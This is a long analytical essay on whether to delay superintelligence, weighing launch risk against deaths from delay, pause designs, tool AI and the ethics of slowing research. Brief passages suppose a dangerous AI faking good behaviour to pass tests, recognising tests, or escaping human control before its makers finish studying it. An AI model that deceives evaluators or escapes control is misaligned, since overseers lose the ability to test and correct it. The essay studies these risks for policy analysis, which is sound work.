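Economists can estimate γ, which measures how quickly utility diminishes, from how people save, work and insure themselves, but those choices involve risks to one person or one family. Growiec and Prettner mention an evolutionary argument that people should be more averse to a risk that strikes everyone at once than to the same risk spread across individuals. Jones's models treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, which would justify lower limits on acceptable risk than his. Measuring how people behave towards their own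 risks cannot show whether those people are right.

How to interpret these limits also depends on whether people can wait. Jones's 29% is the highest risk at which launching is better than never launching, so it doesn't show that anyone should launch at 29%. He says that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and that his calculations apply only then. Suppose that AI would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate, and that each year of waiting cut launch risk by a tenth. With γ = 2, his planner should wait until the risk had fallen to about 5%. Bostrom's timing model gives 19%, mainly because 2.5% of people die each year in it, compared with 1% in Jones's.

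An online post extends Jones's model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, by adding the option of a pause. Its first results contained a coding error that could miss the best length of pause. The corrected version, from August 2025, recommends pausing under some assumptions. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell let growth itself change the risk, so that faster growth is safer in some cases.

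## Whether waiting makes advanced AI safer

Delaying advanced AI by a year is worth the lives lost to the delay only if it makes the eventual launch safer. For that to happen, someone has to use the year to improve the system or find out how dangerous it is. The year also has to pass without some other catastrophe.

### Launch risk and background risk

Humanity faces the risk from launching advanced AI once, but it faces the risk of extinction from other causes every year until the launch. Suppose that waiting ten years would lower the launch risk from 5% to 4%, and that the risk from other causes is 0.2% a year. Over ten years, the risk from other causes adds up to about 2%, which is more than the one percentage point gained by waiting, so the wait would make extinction more likely.

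*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* summarises a rule from Binder (2021) for this trade-off. The best time to launch is when the yearly proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch equals the yearly background risk. If that chance rises from 90% to 91% in a year, it has increased by 1.1%, and the wait was worthwhile if the background risk that year was below 1.1%.

If p is launch risk, r the rate of safety progress and b the yearly background risk, a year's wait raises the chance of a safe launch by about r × p. The rule is then:

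rp / (1 − p) = b, which gives p = b / (b + r)

This is nearly the same as Bostrom's stopping rule. He counts every death, so he uses the yearly death rate, while someone who cares only about extinction would use humanity's yearly risk of extinction. That risk is much smaller, so the acceptable launch risk is too:

| Background risk per year | Launch at this risk if safety improves by 10% a year | If safety improves by 1% a year |
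|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |

Under the rule, humanity should not wait forever if background risk stays above some minimum, because it would eventually die out anyway. When to launch also depends on who applies the rule. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war would launch at a 9% risk, even though humanity as a whole, with a background risk of 0.1%, should wait until the risk was below 1%.

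### What else could go wrong during the wait

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, roughly estimated how much AI risk waiting would remove and how much risk from other dangers it would add. He guessed that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point. For the other dangers he used estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*: about one in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and less for natural disasters and natural pandemics. Together these come to about 0.003% a year, so on these figures a year of research would remove some 300 times as much risk as the wait would add.

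New technologies other than AI are a bigger worry. Ord puts the risk this century at one in 30 for engineered pandemics, one in 30 for unforeseen dangers and one in 50 for other human-caused dangers, or about 8% in total. McAleese notes that this is close to Ord's 10% for AI, and concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the others, but could increase it if not.

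Comparing totals for a century is a little misleading, though, because the best date depends on how fast each risk changes. Spread evenly, 8% per century is about 0.08% a year, a twelfth of the percentage point by which McAleese expects a year of research to reduce risk. On his figures, delay reduces total risk until research yields less than about a tenth of a point a year. But these figures are guesses, and he aims only to get the order of magnitude right. That is precise enough when one number is 300 times the other, but here a tenfold error would nearly close the twelvefold gap.

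The order in which technologies arrive also matters. In 1999, Yudkowsky wanted AI to come before nanotechnology for this reason. If superintelligence came last, people would have to survive the other dangerous technologies and then the launch of superintelligence. McAleese objects that hurrying AI for this reason leaves less time for alignment. He prefers to slow down the dangerous technologies, including synthetic biology, and speed up the protective ones. This would allow more time for alignment without adding background risk, but he admits that the necessary cooperation may be hard to get.

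Background risk could also be much higher than Ord thinks. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on a 2014 book by Bostrom, reports an argument for this from Kenzi Amodei. There are about 10²² detectable stars, but nobody has seen a civilization spreading among them, so something may stop nearly all civilizations before they get that far. A rogue AI is probably not the cause, since an AI that took over its makers' planet and then colonized space would be just as visible as they would have been. The danger may therefore come before advanced AI. One participant replied that the known risks aren't nearly deadly enough to explain why we see no other civilizations, which suggests that we are already past whatever stops the others. Another pointed out that an AI could destroy a civilization and then never spread into space. The argument is a reason to distrust very low estimates of background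 risk, but it doesn't identify any danger that a faster launch would avoid.

### Whether faster growth shortens the danger

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that speeding up technology in general usually makes a catastrophe less likely in the long run. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends on how advanced technology is. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage in which many people can engineer diseases and nobody has a good defence. If the risk is 0.2% a year and the stage lasts a century, the total risk is 18%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the total risk is just under 10%. If technology stops advancing halfway through, the danger never ends, so a catastrophe is bound to happen eventually.

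Speed helps here only if a safer stage lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect one because, as in Jones's models, richer people accept less risk, so they give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk rises and then falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economists' term for problems that get worse and then better as a country grows richer. The prospect of a richer future also gives people more reason to protect it now.

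In the worked example, the yearly risk is 0.1% and humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. Standing still for ten years would lower it by about the same amount, so the standstill would be worthwhile if it cut launch risk by more than about one percentage point.

The argument also assumes that all technologies speed up together and that governments choose safety policies close to the best available. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where the first assumption fails. Safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and humanity's chance of survival falls to zero. AI that improves faster than people learn to control it would be such a case.

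Most importantly, the risk in the main model comes from having a technology, whereas launch risk comes from taking a new step. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model risky steps, and the result is ambiguous. If the danger of each step doesn't depend on how quickly the next one follows, speed changes when a catastrophe happens but not whether it happens. If taking several steps at once makes each more dangerous, speed is harmful unless policy responds strongly enough. They add that their work is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since faster growth helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

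In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but few supporters of an AI pause want that. It is a much weaker argument against delaying one particular launch.

Two objections to an early version of the model appear in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion from 2019. One commenter thought that if growth stopped for 1,000 years, the yearly risk would fall almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. That seems right for laboratory accidents but not for nuclear weapons, which would still exist. The second objection was that rich countries would go on building dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered, however high their consumption. Growiec and Prettner also note that a lack of coordination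 could stop the risk from falling. An AI in charge might also underestimate the risks of growth if people had fixed its values before anyone recognised those risks.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers the same problem for biology. It gives a 25% chance that experts are right about how dangerous the coming period is, a 50% chance that slower science could still postpone that period, and a 50% chance that faster science couldn't end it sooner. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that faster science makes extinction more likely in this way. The paper argues that most efforts to speed up science need not account for the danger, but that targeted work to reduce it is still worthwhile.

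### Learning before an irreversible step

Waiting can also help without making the system any safer, if people learn whether it is dangerous before they depend on it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) mentions a model by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) in which society adopts a technology gradually while learning about its harms.

A two-year example, constructed for this report, shows why learning matters. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, using it everywhere saves 40 million lives a year, the optimistic figure for all causes of death. If it is dangerous, using it everywhere kills all 8.2 billion people. In the second year, people use it everywhere unless they have found that it is dangerous.

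| First year | Expected lives saved that year | Expected deaths caused by the AI | Compared with using it everywhere now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it everywhere | 36 million | 820 million | |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 820 million | 36 million worse |
| Wait, with tests that would catch a danger half the time | 0 | 410 million | 374 million better |
| Use it in a tenth of cases, which reveals any danger and does a tenth of the harm | 3.6 million | 82 million | 706 million better |
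| Use it in a tenth of cases, where any danger kills everyone | 3.6 million | 820 million | 32 million worse |

If the chance of danger is 10%, the tests would need to catch a dangerous system only about one time in 20 to justify the year's wait. If the chance is 1%, they would need to catch it about half the time. But if a dangerous system could pass every test by faking good behaviour, people would learn nothing from waiting.

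Gradual adoption has the best result in the table as long as limited use does limited harm. This holds for an AI that gives bad medical advice, because doctors can stop using it after the first mistakes. It may not hold for a misaligned superintelligence, which might need only one opportunity to escape. In that case, people would have to learn from weaker systems or from tests in isolation.

### How fast safety improves

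Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Doctors can compare death rates with and without a treatment, but no AI has caused human extinction, so researchers have no rate to compare. They can count how often an AI misbehaves in tests, but halving that number might not halve the risk of launching it, because the system may recognise the tests, or because a method that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones.

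So people have to rely on guesses, which differ enormously. McAleese's guess takes one percentage point off a 50% risk in the first year, a relative reduction of 2%. In Gan's main scenario, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger, or 64% a year. Gan inferred this rate from a judgement by the AI Futures Project that a strict safety regime could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and he calls his numbers consequences of such judgements rather than estimates.

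It is unclear whether progress in safety research will speed up or slow down. McAleese expects researchers to solve the easiest problems first, which would slow later progress. But more people are joining the field, and their experiments become more relevant as it gets clearer how a superintelligence will work. He guesses that these effects roughly cancel out. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once the advanced system exists.

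Dario Amodei is also optimistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that slowing the growth of AI's abilities could give researchers another year or two to work on alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). According to Gan, Amodei thinks today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan accepts this as a reason for hope but says it doesn't give regulators a number they can rely on.

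How much a year would be worth depends mainly on that number. Suppose launch risk is 10%:

| Safety progress per year | Launch risk after one year | Expected lives saved by the lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | 8 million |
| 10% | 9% | 82 million |
| 64% | 3.6% | 530 million |

Delaying advanced AI by a year leads to between 620,000 and 40 million extra deaths, depending on how much AI can do for medicine. If the year brings 10% progress on safety, the delay still saves more lives than are lost, even under the most optimistic assumption about AI's medical benefits. With only 1% progress, whether it saves more lives depends on how good the cures would be.

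### When a pause would help most

Gan's model shows why the timing of a pause matters. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power between customers, research into more capable AI and safety research. The model covers the period from when AI can do all of software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. The AI Futures Project thinks this period would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

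Suppose the company pauses for a year at the start and keeps doing its usual amount of safety research. The following figures use Gan's formula with different rates of safety progress:

| How productive safety research is | Probability of catastrophe after the pause |
|---|---|
| It achieves nothing | 76% |
| Half as productive as in Gan's scenario | 57% |
| As in Gan's scenario | 40% |
| Twice as productive | 17% |

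If safety research achieves nothing, the pause makes things slightly worse, because the existing AI stays dangerous for another year. If the company shifts the computing power it used for research into more capable AI to safety, the probability of catastrophe after the pause is 15% in Gan's scenario. If it gives all its computing power to customers instead, safety knowledge grows at half the usual speed.

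These results conflict with Bostrom's advice to hurry at first and pause at the end. In Gan's scenario, the value of another month's pause falls over time and turns negative after about 16 months. By the end, the mere existence of the most advanced model carries a risk of about 45% a month. A later pause is clearly better only if safety research becomes much more productive as AI improves and early results lose much of their value. In Gan's example, research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge fades. The best pause then starts after nine months and leaves a 27% probability of catastrophe, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

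Bostrom and Gan disagree about whether researchers can study a finished system safely. Bostrom assumes they can, and that people therefore face only ordinary dangers while they wait for the launch. In Gan's scenario, the system may escape human control before its makers have finished studying it. If companies can't reliably contain their most advanced systems, they should pause before building them.

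Gan also tests whether a government could promise both safety and speed. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping each company's risk at, for example, 1% a month. It also thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so Gan allows a delay of at most 12 months. Using a slightly looser risk cap, he finds that no policy can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as in his scenario.

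At 69%, a company could keep both by spending a year entirely on safety, then developing AI at the original pace while putting its spare computing power into safety. The probability of catastrophe would be 8%, but customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The model assumes that the company obeys the rules and that the danger ends with the 18-month period or its delayed equivalent.

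### How a pause can backfire

A real pause might not go the way it does in a model. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits of AI.

If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help more. If campaigners fail to get a pause and no disaster follows, people may ignore their later warnings. These are good reasons to be careful about predicting the date of a catastrophe. But supporters of an early pause can reply that, in Gan's scenario, safety research done early protects people from every later system.

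A pause could also push work underground, or to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative countries. If it exempted national security, the armed forces might take over development, bringing more interest in destructive uses, less openness and a greater danger of a coup. Countries that sign an agreement might cheat, or go to war over accusations of cheating. Even calling for a pause could convince governments that AI is a strategic prize. Supporters answer that inspectors could monitor the computing power that AI needs. Gan cites research suggesting that inspectors could detect its use and distinguish training a model from running one. Such monitoring helps with large data centres but less with secret improvements in software.

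Another worry is that computers and algorithms would keep improving during the pause. AI might then leap ahead when the pause ended, giving society no time to get used to the stages in between. McAleese adds that cheap hardware would let more groups build a superintelligence, including some too poor to pay for safety work. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would address this directly, since it covers computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms.

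In Gan's model, extra computing power is useful. If computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late can keep to its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend much of the rest on safety. But someone would have to stop the company from using the extra power to go faster, just when it was most eager to catch up.

Regulation could do harm as well. Companies might spend time on paperwork that does nothing to reduce the real danger, and the rules could slow useful products. A state strong enough to enforce a pause might become more authoritarian. A pause might cause a recession, leaving people more pessimistic and more inclined to fight over existing resources. Campaigns could lead some supporters to violence, and AI companies might respond by playing down the risks and cutting safety researchers' funding and influence. Most of these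 objections apply to any strict regulation of AI, and they are better arguments for designing it well than for rejecting it.

People would also live for longer with the dangers of existing AI, which a more advanced system might have reduced. Binder's rule already includes this as a background risk. Finally, a short pause might become permanent. Supporters could agree in advance to end it on a fixed date or once the system met a safety standard. However, the system might still be unsafe on that date, and applying a standard would require measuring the risk, which nobody can do yet.

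Bostrom gives no probabilities for the items on his list, so it doesn't show that a pause would do more harm than good. He also mentions possible benefits of a campaign that fails, such as more money for safety research and better preparation for advanced AI.

### Who would do the pausing

Which of these dangers matter most depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom considers three possibilities.

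A leading company could pause and give up some of its lead. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. If the danger is obvious by then, the competitor might agree to stop too. But he thinks any lead is only a few months. In Gan's scenario, a three-month pause at the start, with the usual amount of safety research, would cut the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to about 66%.

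A government could impose a longer pause on every company in its territory. Bostrom thinks this brings more danger of bureaucracy, military control and coups. He also thinks the pause is more likely to become permanent if it results from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for technical reasons. A government could instead allow a launch once a system met safety standards. He thinks this might be better in theory, but that it would be hard to write precise enough standards.

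An international ban could cover countries that would otherwise race ahead and, with good inspections, military projects. But it is the most likely to become permanent, because development would stop everywhere. The organisation enforcing it might also gain too much power, yet without strong enforcement, the countries least willing to cooperate would carry on alone. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited agreement. If the United States and China were about to build dangerous systems at the same time, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

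Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date. According to Bostrom, they suggest genetically engineering a team of extraordinarily intelligent people who could help humanity build superintelligence safely. McAleese also sees some promise in this, because alignment may require more foresight than building AI by trial and error. But such people would probably need about 30 years to be born, grow up and learn the field. At today's death rate, at least a fifth of the people now alive would die in that time.

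## Whether the cures can be had without superintelligence

Every estimate so far of the harm from delay assumes that the same AI would provide the cures and pose the danger. If less dangerous AI could find many of the cures, people would lose much less by postponing superintelligence.

### Tools with no aims of their own

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person could, but it can't make plans or send an email, and making its predictions more accurate wouldn't give it those abilities. AlphaGenome, another Google DeepMind system, takes in up to a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how active each gene is. It matched or beat the best rival models in 25 of 26 tests of predicting what a mutation does, according to *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026).

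Such predictions are useful for cancer research because many mutations lie outside genes, where their effects are hard to guess. In one test, AlphaGenome predicted that a mutation of this kind could switch on TAL1, a gene involved in a form of leukaemia, according to BiopharmaTrend's *DeepMind introduces new AI tool for predicting effects of human DNA variants*. Biologists already knew this, so the test checked the tool without adding to medical knowledge. AlphaGenome can't predict who will fall ill, and it does worse when a mutation is more than 100,000 DNA letters from the gene it affects.

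People can misuse tools like these, and the tools can make mistakes, but they have no aims to pursue against their makers. More and better tools would therefore bring some of the cures with almost none of the risk from misaligned AI.

### Choosing the order of inventions

Favouring such tools over general AI would be a case of differential technological development, which Bostrom (2002) proposed in *Existential Risks*. McAleese applies this idea, preferring to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

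Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turn this into a principle for governments and research funders. They want funders to favour three kinds of technology over the dangerous kind:

- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, as better alignment methods would.
- Defensive technologies protect people without changing it, as vaccines could against engineered diseases.
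- Substitutes bring similar benefits with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

Specialised medical AI would be a substitute for superintelligence, at least as a source of cures.

The principle works only if people can tell in advance which inventions are dangerous and can change the order in which they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, and point to how governments have sped up low-emission energy. But predictions can go wrong. In a passage that *Differential technological development* quotes, Bostrom listed information technology among the things to pursue "as vigorously as possible", because it could make people collectively smarter and help them enforce regulations. Two decades later, faster computers are a large part of why superintelligence seems close.

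Safer, specialised tools may also depend on research into riskier, more general AI. AlphaFold uses a technique called attention, which researchers first developed for translating languages. If governments had stopped work on language models in 2014, AlphaFold might have arrived later or worked less well. This objection to slowing general AI is weaker now than it would have been then, because the specialised tools already exist and researchers can improve them directly.

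### Where a rule would draw the line

Companies could easily evade a rule that exempted medical AI by calling any general model a medical research assistant. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes regulating AI systems by their abilities instead. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He takes the letters to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks the worst dangers come from systems strong in all three. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he calls the alternative to AGI "Tool AI".

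The table applies his proposed rules to four kinds of system. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

| System | Strong in | Needed before training | Needed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Intelligence | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on its use |
| A chatbot that matches experts but takes no actions | Intelligence and generality | Registration | A safety case and independent tests |
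| A research agent that matches experts and works alone | All three | Official approval of a safety plan | A guarantee that the risk stays within a set limit, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| Anything above a cap on computing power | Any | Banned | Banned |

The cap would start at 10²⁷ calculations for training, which Aguirre said was more than anyone had yet used, and 10²⁰ calculations a second for running a system. Countries could lift the ban by international agreement. Developers of systems strong in all three respects would also be liable for any harm their systems caused, even if they had not been careless. Aguirre hopes this would lead companies to build narrower or more passive systems.

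Most specialised medical tools use far too little computing power to reach the cap. But the cap would weaken as methods improved. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing power needed to recognise images at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general AI improved as fast, a company could stay under the cap with a system that would have needed nearly 100 times as much computing power five years earlier. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and it might eventually catch useful tools as well. Aguirre also admits that improving a system greatly in one of the three respects tends to improve it in the others.

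He accepts that it will take longer to cure all diseases and calls this "a real cost", but he thinks people should wait until they can build AGI safely, because almost everyone would still get the benefits. That is roughly true if the wait is short. At today's death rate, though, about 7% of the people now alive would die within ten years, and at least a quarter within 40, unless specialised tools saved some of them.

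### What general systems add

The main objection is that specialised tools speed up only single steps, while much of research consists of reading, planning and judging what to try next. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 10 of them spent working out protein shapes. A perfect tool for that step would cut the project to 90 days. If reading, planning and analysis take another 50 days, a general system that halved that time would cut the original 100 days to 75.

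Laboratories have begun to use general systems in this way. In Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), Jonah Cool of Anthropic and Grace Huynh of the Allen Institute, a research centre, say that AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, are helping with the analysis, labelling and coordination that can stretch research over years. Anthropic's *Accelerating scientific research* describes Biomni, a Stanford University system that lets an agent choose among hundreds of specialised programs and datasets in response to a researcher's request in plain English. If general systems make specialised tools productive, a rule that slowed general systems would also slow medicine.

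Aguirre answers that people can do this part of the work. He argues that the world already has millions of researchers and needs to give them better tools, not replace them with what he calls "a million digital geniuses". This is persuasive if a shortage of thinking isn't what holds research back. Javorsky and others argue that clinical trials and bad incentives are the main obstacles to cures. If they are right, superintelligence would add less to what specialised tools can do, and people would lose less by delaying it. But if Piper was right in 2023 that medicine is short of talent, better tools for existing researchers would be a poor substitute for superintelligence.

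### An enzyme system and a dispute over credit

In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that agents running on Claude, its general AI model, had made a discovery involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic's biologists had told the agents to search a huge database of DNA for "interesting new examples", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

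The 950 agents searched for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for enzymes of this type and chose 20 for closer study, Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed a CRISPR-like pattern of repeated DNA beside the gene for one of the enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. It wrote a report for people to review. Human scientists then analysed the find and did all the laboratory experiments.

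The enzyme was already known, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and a second, unidentified protein as parts of a larger system. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Anthropic published the results before other scientists had reviewed them.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". According to The Insider, a Russian news site summarising a New York Times report, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He also says his group used the same data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic says Claude found for itself. He had worked with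 Claude for three years and given it drafts of his dissertation.

Mestre told CNN, whose report Scripps News carried, that he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He said his material might have reached Claude through its training, but he thought it more plausible that people had contributed more knowledge and direction than Anthropic had suggested. Anthropic replied that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

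No public evidence shows that Claude used Mestre's work, and separate groups often reach the same result. But experts clearly played a large part in the discovery. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. They knew which family of enzymes was worth searching and could recognise a promising result.

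The speed also came more from the number of agents than from superior insight. If all 950 agents worked throughout, they spent about 20,000 hours on the search, or ten working years for one person. Anthropic says such an analysis would take an experienced scientist weeks to months. Still, the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting, which AlphaFold can't do. Gustavo Sudre, who studies AI and brain imaging at King's College London, calls this "a real shift", but says that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

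Agents like these would probably count as strong in all three of Aguirre's respects, so his rules would require a company to get official approval before training the model behind them. He also wants people to stay closely involved in what an AI system does. How much this slowed the work would depend on what they had to check. Spending a minute on each of the 200,000 genes would take one person more than a year and a half of working time, whereas spending an hour on each of the 20 finalists would take 20 hours. Checking only the finalists would keep most of the speed, but it wouldn't reveal what else the agents had done.

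### Antibiotics, proteins and chemical analysis

Researchers found halicin, an antibiotic candidate from 2020, with a specialised AI model. They trained the model on about 2,300 molecules that they had tested against bacteria, used it to rank about 6,000 existing compounds, and then tested the highest-ranked ones in the laboratory.

The example with a general model comes from research on antibiotic resistance. In 2025, José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked Google's AI co-scientist, a research system built on the general model Gemini, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Such DNA can carry genes that make bacteria more dangerous. Within two days, the system suggested that the DNA uses tails from different viruses to get into new hosts. Penadés's team had reached the same answer after years of work and had published some of the groundwork,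 but not the answer itself. People chose the question, and only their experiments could show that this suggestion was right and the system's others were not. The general model helped explain a mechanism, which is further from a treatment than the possible drug the specialised model found.

General models can also do work that once needed a specialist. Anthropic asked two versions of Claude to design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. The models succeeded for 14 of 15 targets, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. People chose the targets, and two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

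Up to 35.1% of Claude's protein binder designs worked, compared with the usual 10 to 15%, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*. At the best rate, a laboratory would need to make about three designs for each one that worked, instead of about eight. But each round of tests still takes weeks. The comparison with human designers is also imperfect, because Claude had access to other people's entries in four of the six design contests Anthropic used, though it had instructions not to use them.

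Adaptyv Bio expects future research to combine both kinds of AI. A general model would plan the work, specialised models would predict and design proteins, and automated laboratories would test the results. This supports the objection that specialised tools alone are not enough. But it doesn't show that the planner has to be a superintelligence, and the models that designed these binders were far from superintelligent.

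Anthropic also gave Claude the raw measurements from a chemical sample. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* reports that Claude put the sample's purity at 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%, and finished its report within 25 minutes. The laboratory took four days to deliver its report, but a chemist needs only 30 minutes to an hour for the analysis itself, so most of the four days must have gone on other things. A laboratory would save those days only by changing how it organised its work, which it could partly do without AI.

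In all of these cases, people did the physical experiments. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, thinks robots are still far from doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Neither AlphaFold nor a general model limited to reading and planning can remove the delay from having people do the experiments.

### The dangers of biological tools

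Specialised tools can also be dangerous, even though they have no aims of their own, because people can misuse them. A program that designs proteins to attach to human cells could help someone design a poison. Aguirre therefore makes an exception to his rules for expert systems in virology, which he would control more strictly even if they were narrow and took no actions by themselves.

Such tools could also make the wait for superintelligence more dangerous. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from engineered pandemics works out at about 0.03% a year. If better biological tools raised this tenfold, a ten-year delay would add about three percentage points of risk, enough to cancel a fall in launch risk from 10% to 7%. This is a good reason to restrict the most dangerous biological tools and to develop vaccines and other defences first, but a weaker reason to hurry superintelligence, which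 could design diseases too.

### What this does to the cost of delay

The more of the benefit that safer AI can deliver, the fewer people die because superintelligence comes later. The optimistic estimate for all causes was 40 million extra deaths for each year of delay. If AI short of superintelligence would prevent 60% of those deaths just as soon, the cost falls to:

40 million × (1 − 0.6) = 16 million

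A year's delay would then have to cut launch risk by more than 0.2 percentage points, rather than 0.5, to save more people than it lost.

The 60% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real share. It is probably higher for diseases that biologists understand well than for ageing, which accounts for most of the benefit in the optimistic case. The share also depends on which systems governments restrict. Medicine would keep the help that today's research agents already give if governments restricted only more capable systems. Restricting the agents as well would lower the share and increase the deaths from each year of delay.

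## Harm, consent and unequal stakes

People could agree on how many lives a delay would save and lose, and still disagree about whether to delay. Many think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, or that nobody should risk another person's life without their consent. It may also matter who gains from speed, since a cancer patient may die because of a one-year delay that would barely affect a healthy 30-year-old.

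### Is slowing research a harm?

In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026), Tristan Harris set out an argument he distrusts, although he lost his own mother to cancer in 2018. If superintelligence can cure cancer, it seems to follow that anyone who slows it down is "essentially letting people die". That is a milder charge than the "murder" in Andreessen's manifesto. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI start-up, takes a position in between, that a forced pause harms the patients who die waiting.

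In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) bases his case for speed largely on faster medicine and greater prosperity for the billions of people alive today. In a forum discussion of Bostrom's paper, he wrote that a pause would probably cause those people "grave harm". A critic objected that they would only miss a benefit, not suffer a harm. For example, a patient can sue the factory whose chemicals gave them cancer, but not the scientist who retired a year before they would have found the cure, or the agency that turned down a grant.

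Barnett answered that a gunman who forces a surgeon to stop an operation harms the patient. He thought a government that forcibly stops companies from developing cures is more like the gunman than like the retired scientist. The critic replied that whether someone harms the patient doesn't depend on force. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient without forcing anyone. Forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but not the people whom later discoveries might have helped. In the critic's view, patients on the operating table have a claim to the surgeon's help, but nobody has a similar claim to discoveries that don't exist yet, except perhaps those that public money has already paid for.

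The critic then conceded that a patient who dies suffers a harm, but said the disease was responsible for it, not the person who slowed the research. He still objected to the word "harm" because people hold a policy that hurts someone to a higher standard than one that fails to help. He was willing to say that a pause costs lives.

Barnett was right that lawsuits are a poor guide, since people often can't sue over a government policy even when it clearly kills people. But his analogy of the gunman who stops an operation is persuasive only because the operation endangers nobody else. If the surgeon's equipment might blow up the hospital, someone who stopped the operation to protect the other patients would not be much like a gunman, even if the patient died. Whether a pause wrongs anybody therefore depends on how dangerous AI is, and Barnett admitted that his case relies heavily on the danger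 being low.

### Jonas, Callahan and Harris on medical research

Philosophers debated the duty to find cures long before anyone expected AI to find them. In *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects* (1969), Hans Jonas asked how far doctors may experiment on people for the sake of later patients. He called progress against disease an optional goal. He thought society would survive slower progress, terrible as it is for those whose illness remains incurable. He saw a greater danger to society in a pursuit of progress so ruthless that it destroyed the moral values that make progress worth having.

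Daniel Callahan developed a similar view in *What Price Better Health?* (2003). He criticised what he called the research imperative, the belief that the promise of cures obliges society to pursue research and can override other moral concerns. He valued medical research as one good among several. Because everyone eventually dies of something, an obligation to cure whatever kills people would never end.

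John Harris argued in *Scientific research is a moral duty* (2005) that people share responsibility for serious harm they could have prevented without unreasonable sacrifice. He also argued that refusing to support research is unfair, because everyone alive benefits from earlier research and those who refuse are free-riding on the people who supported it.

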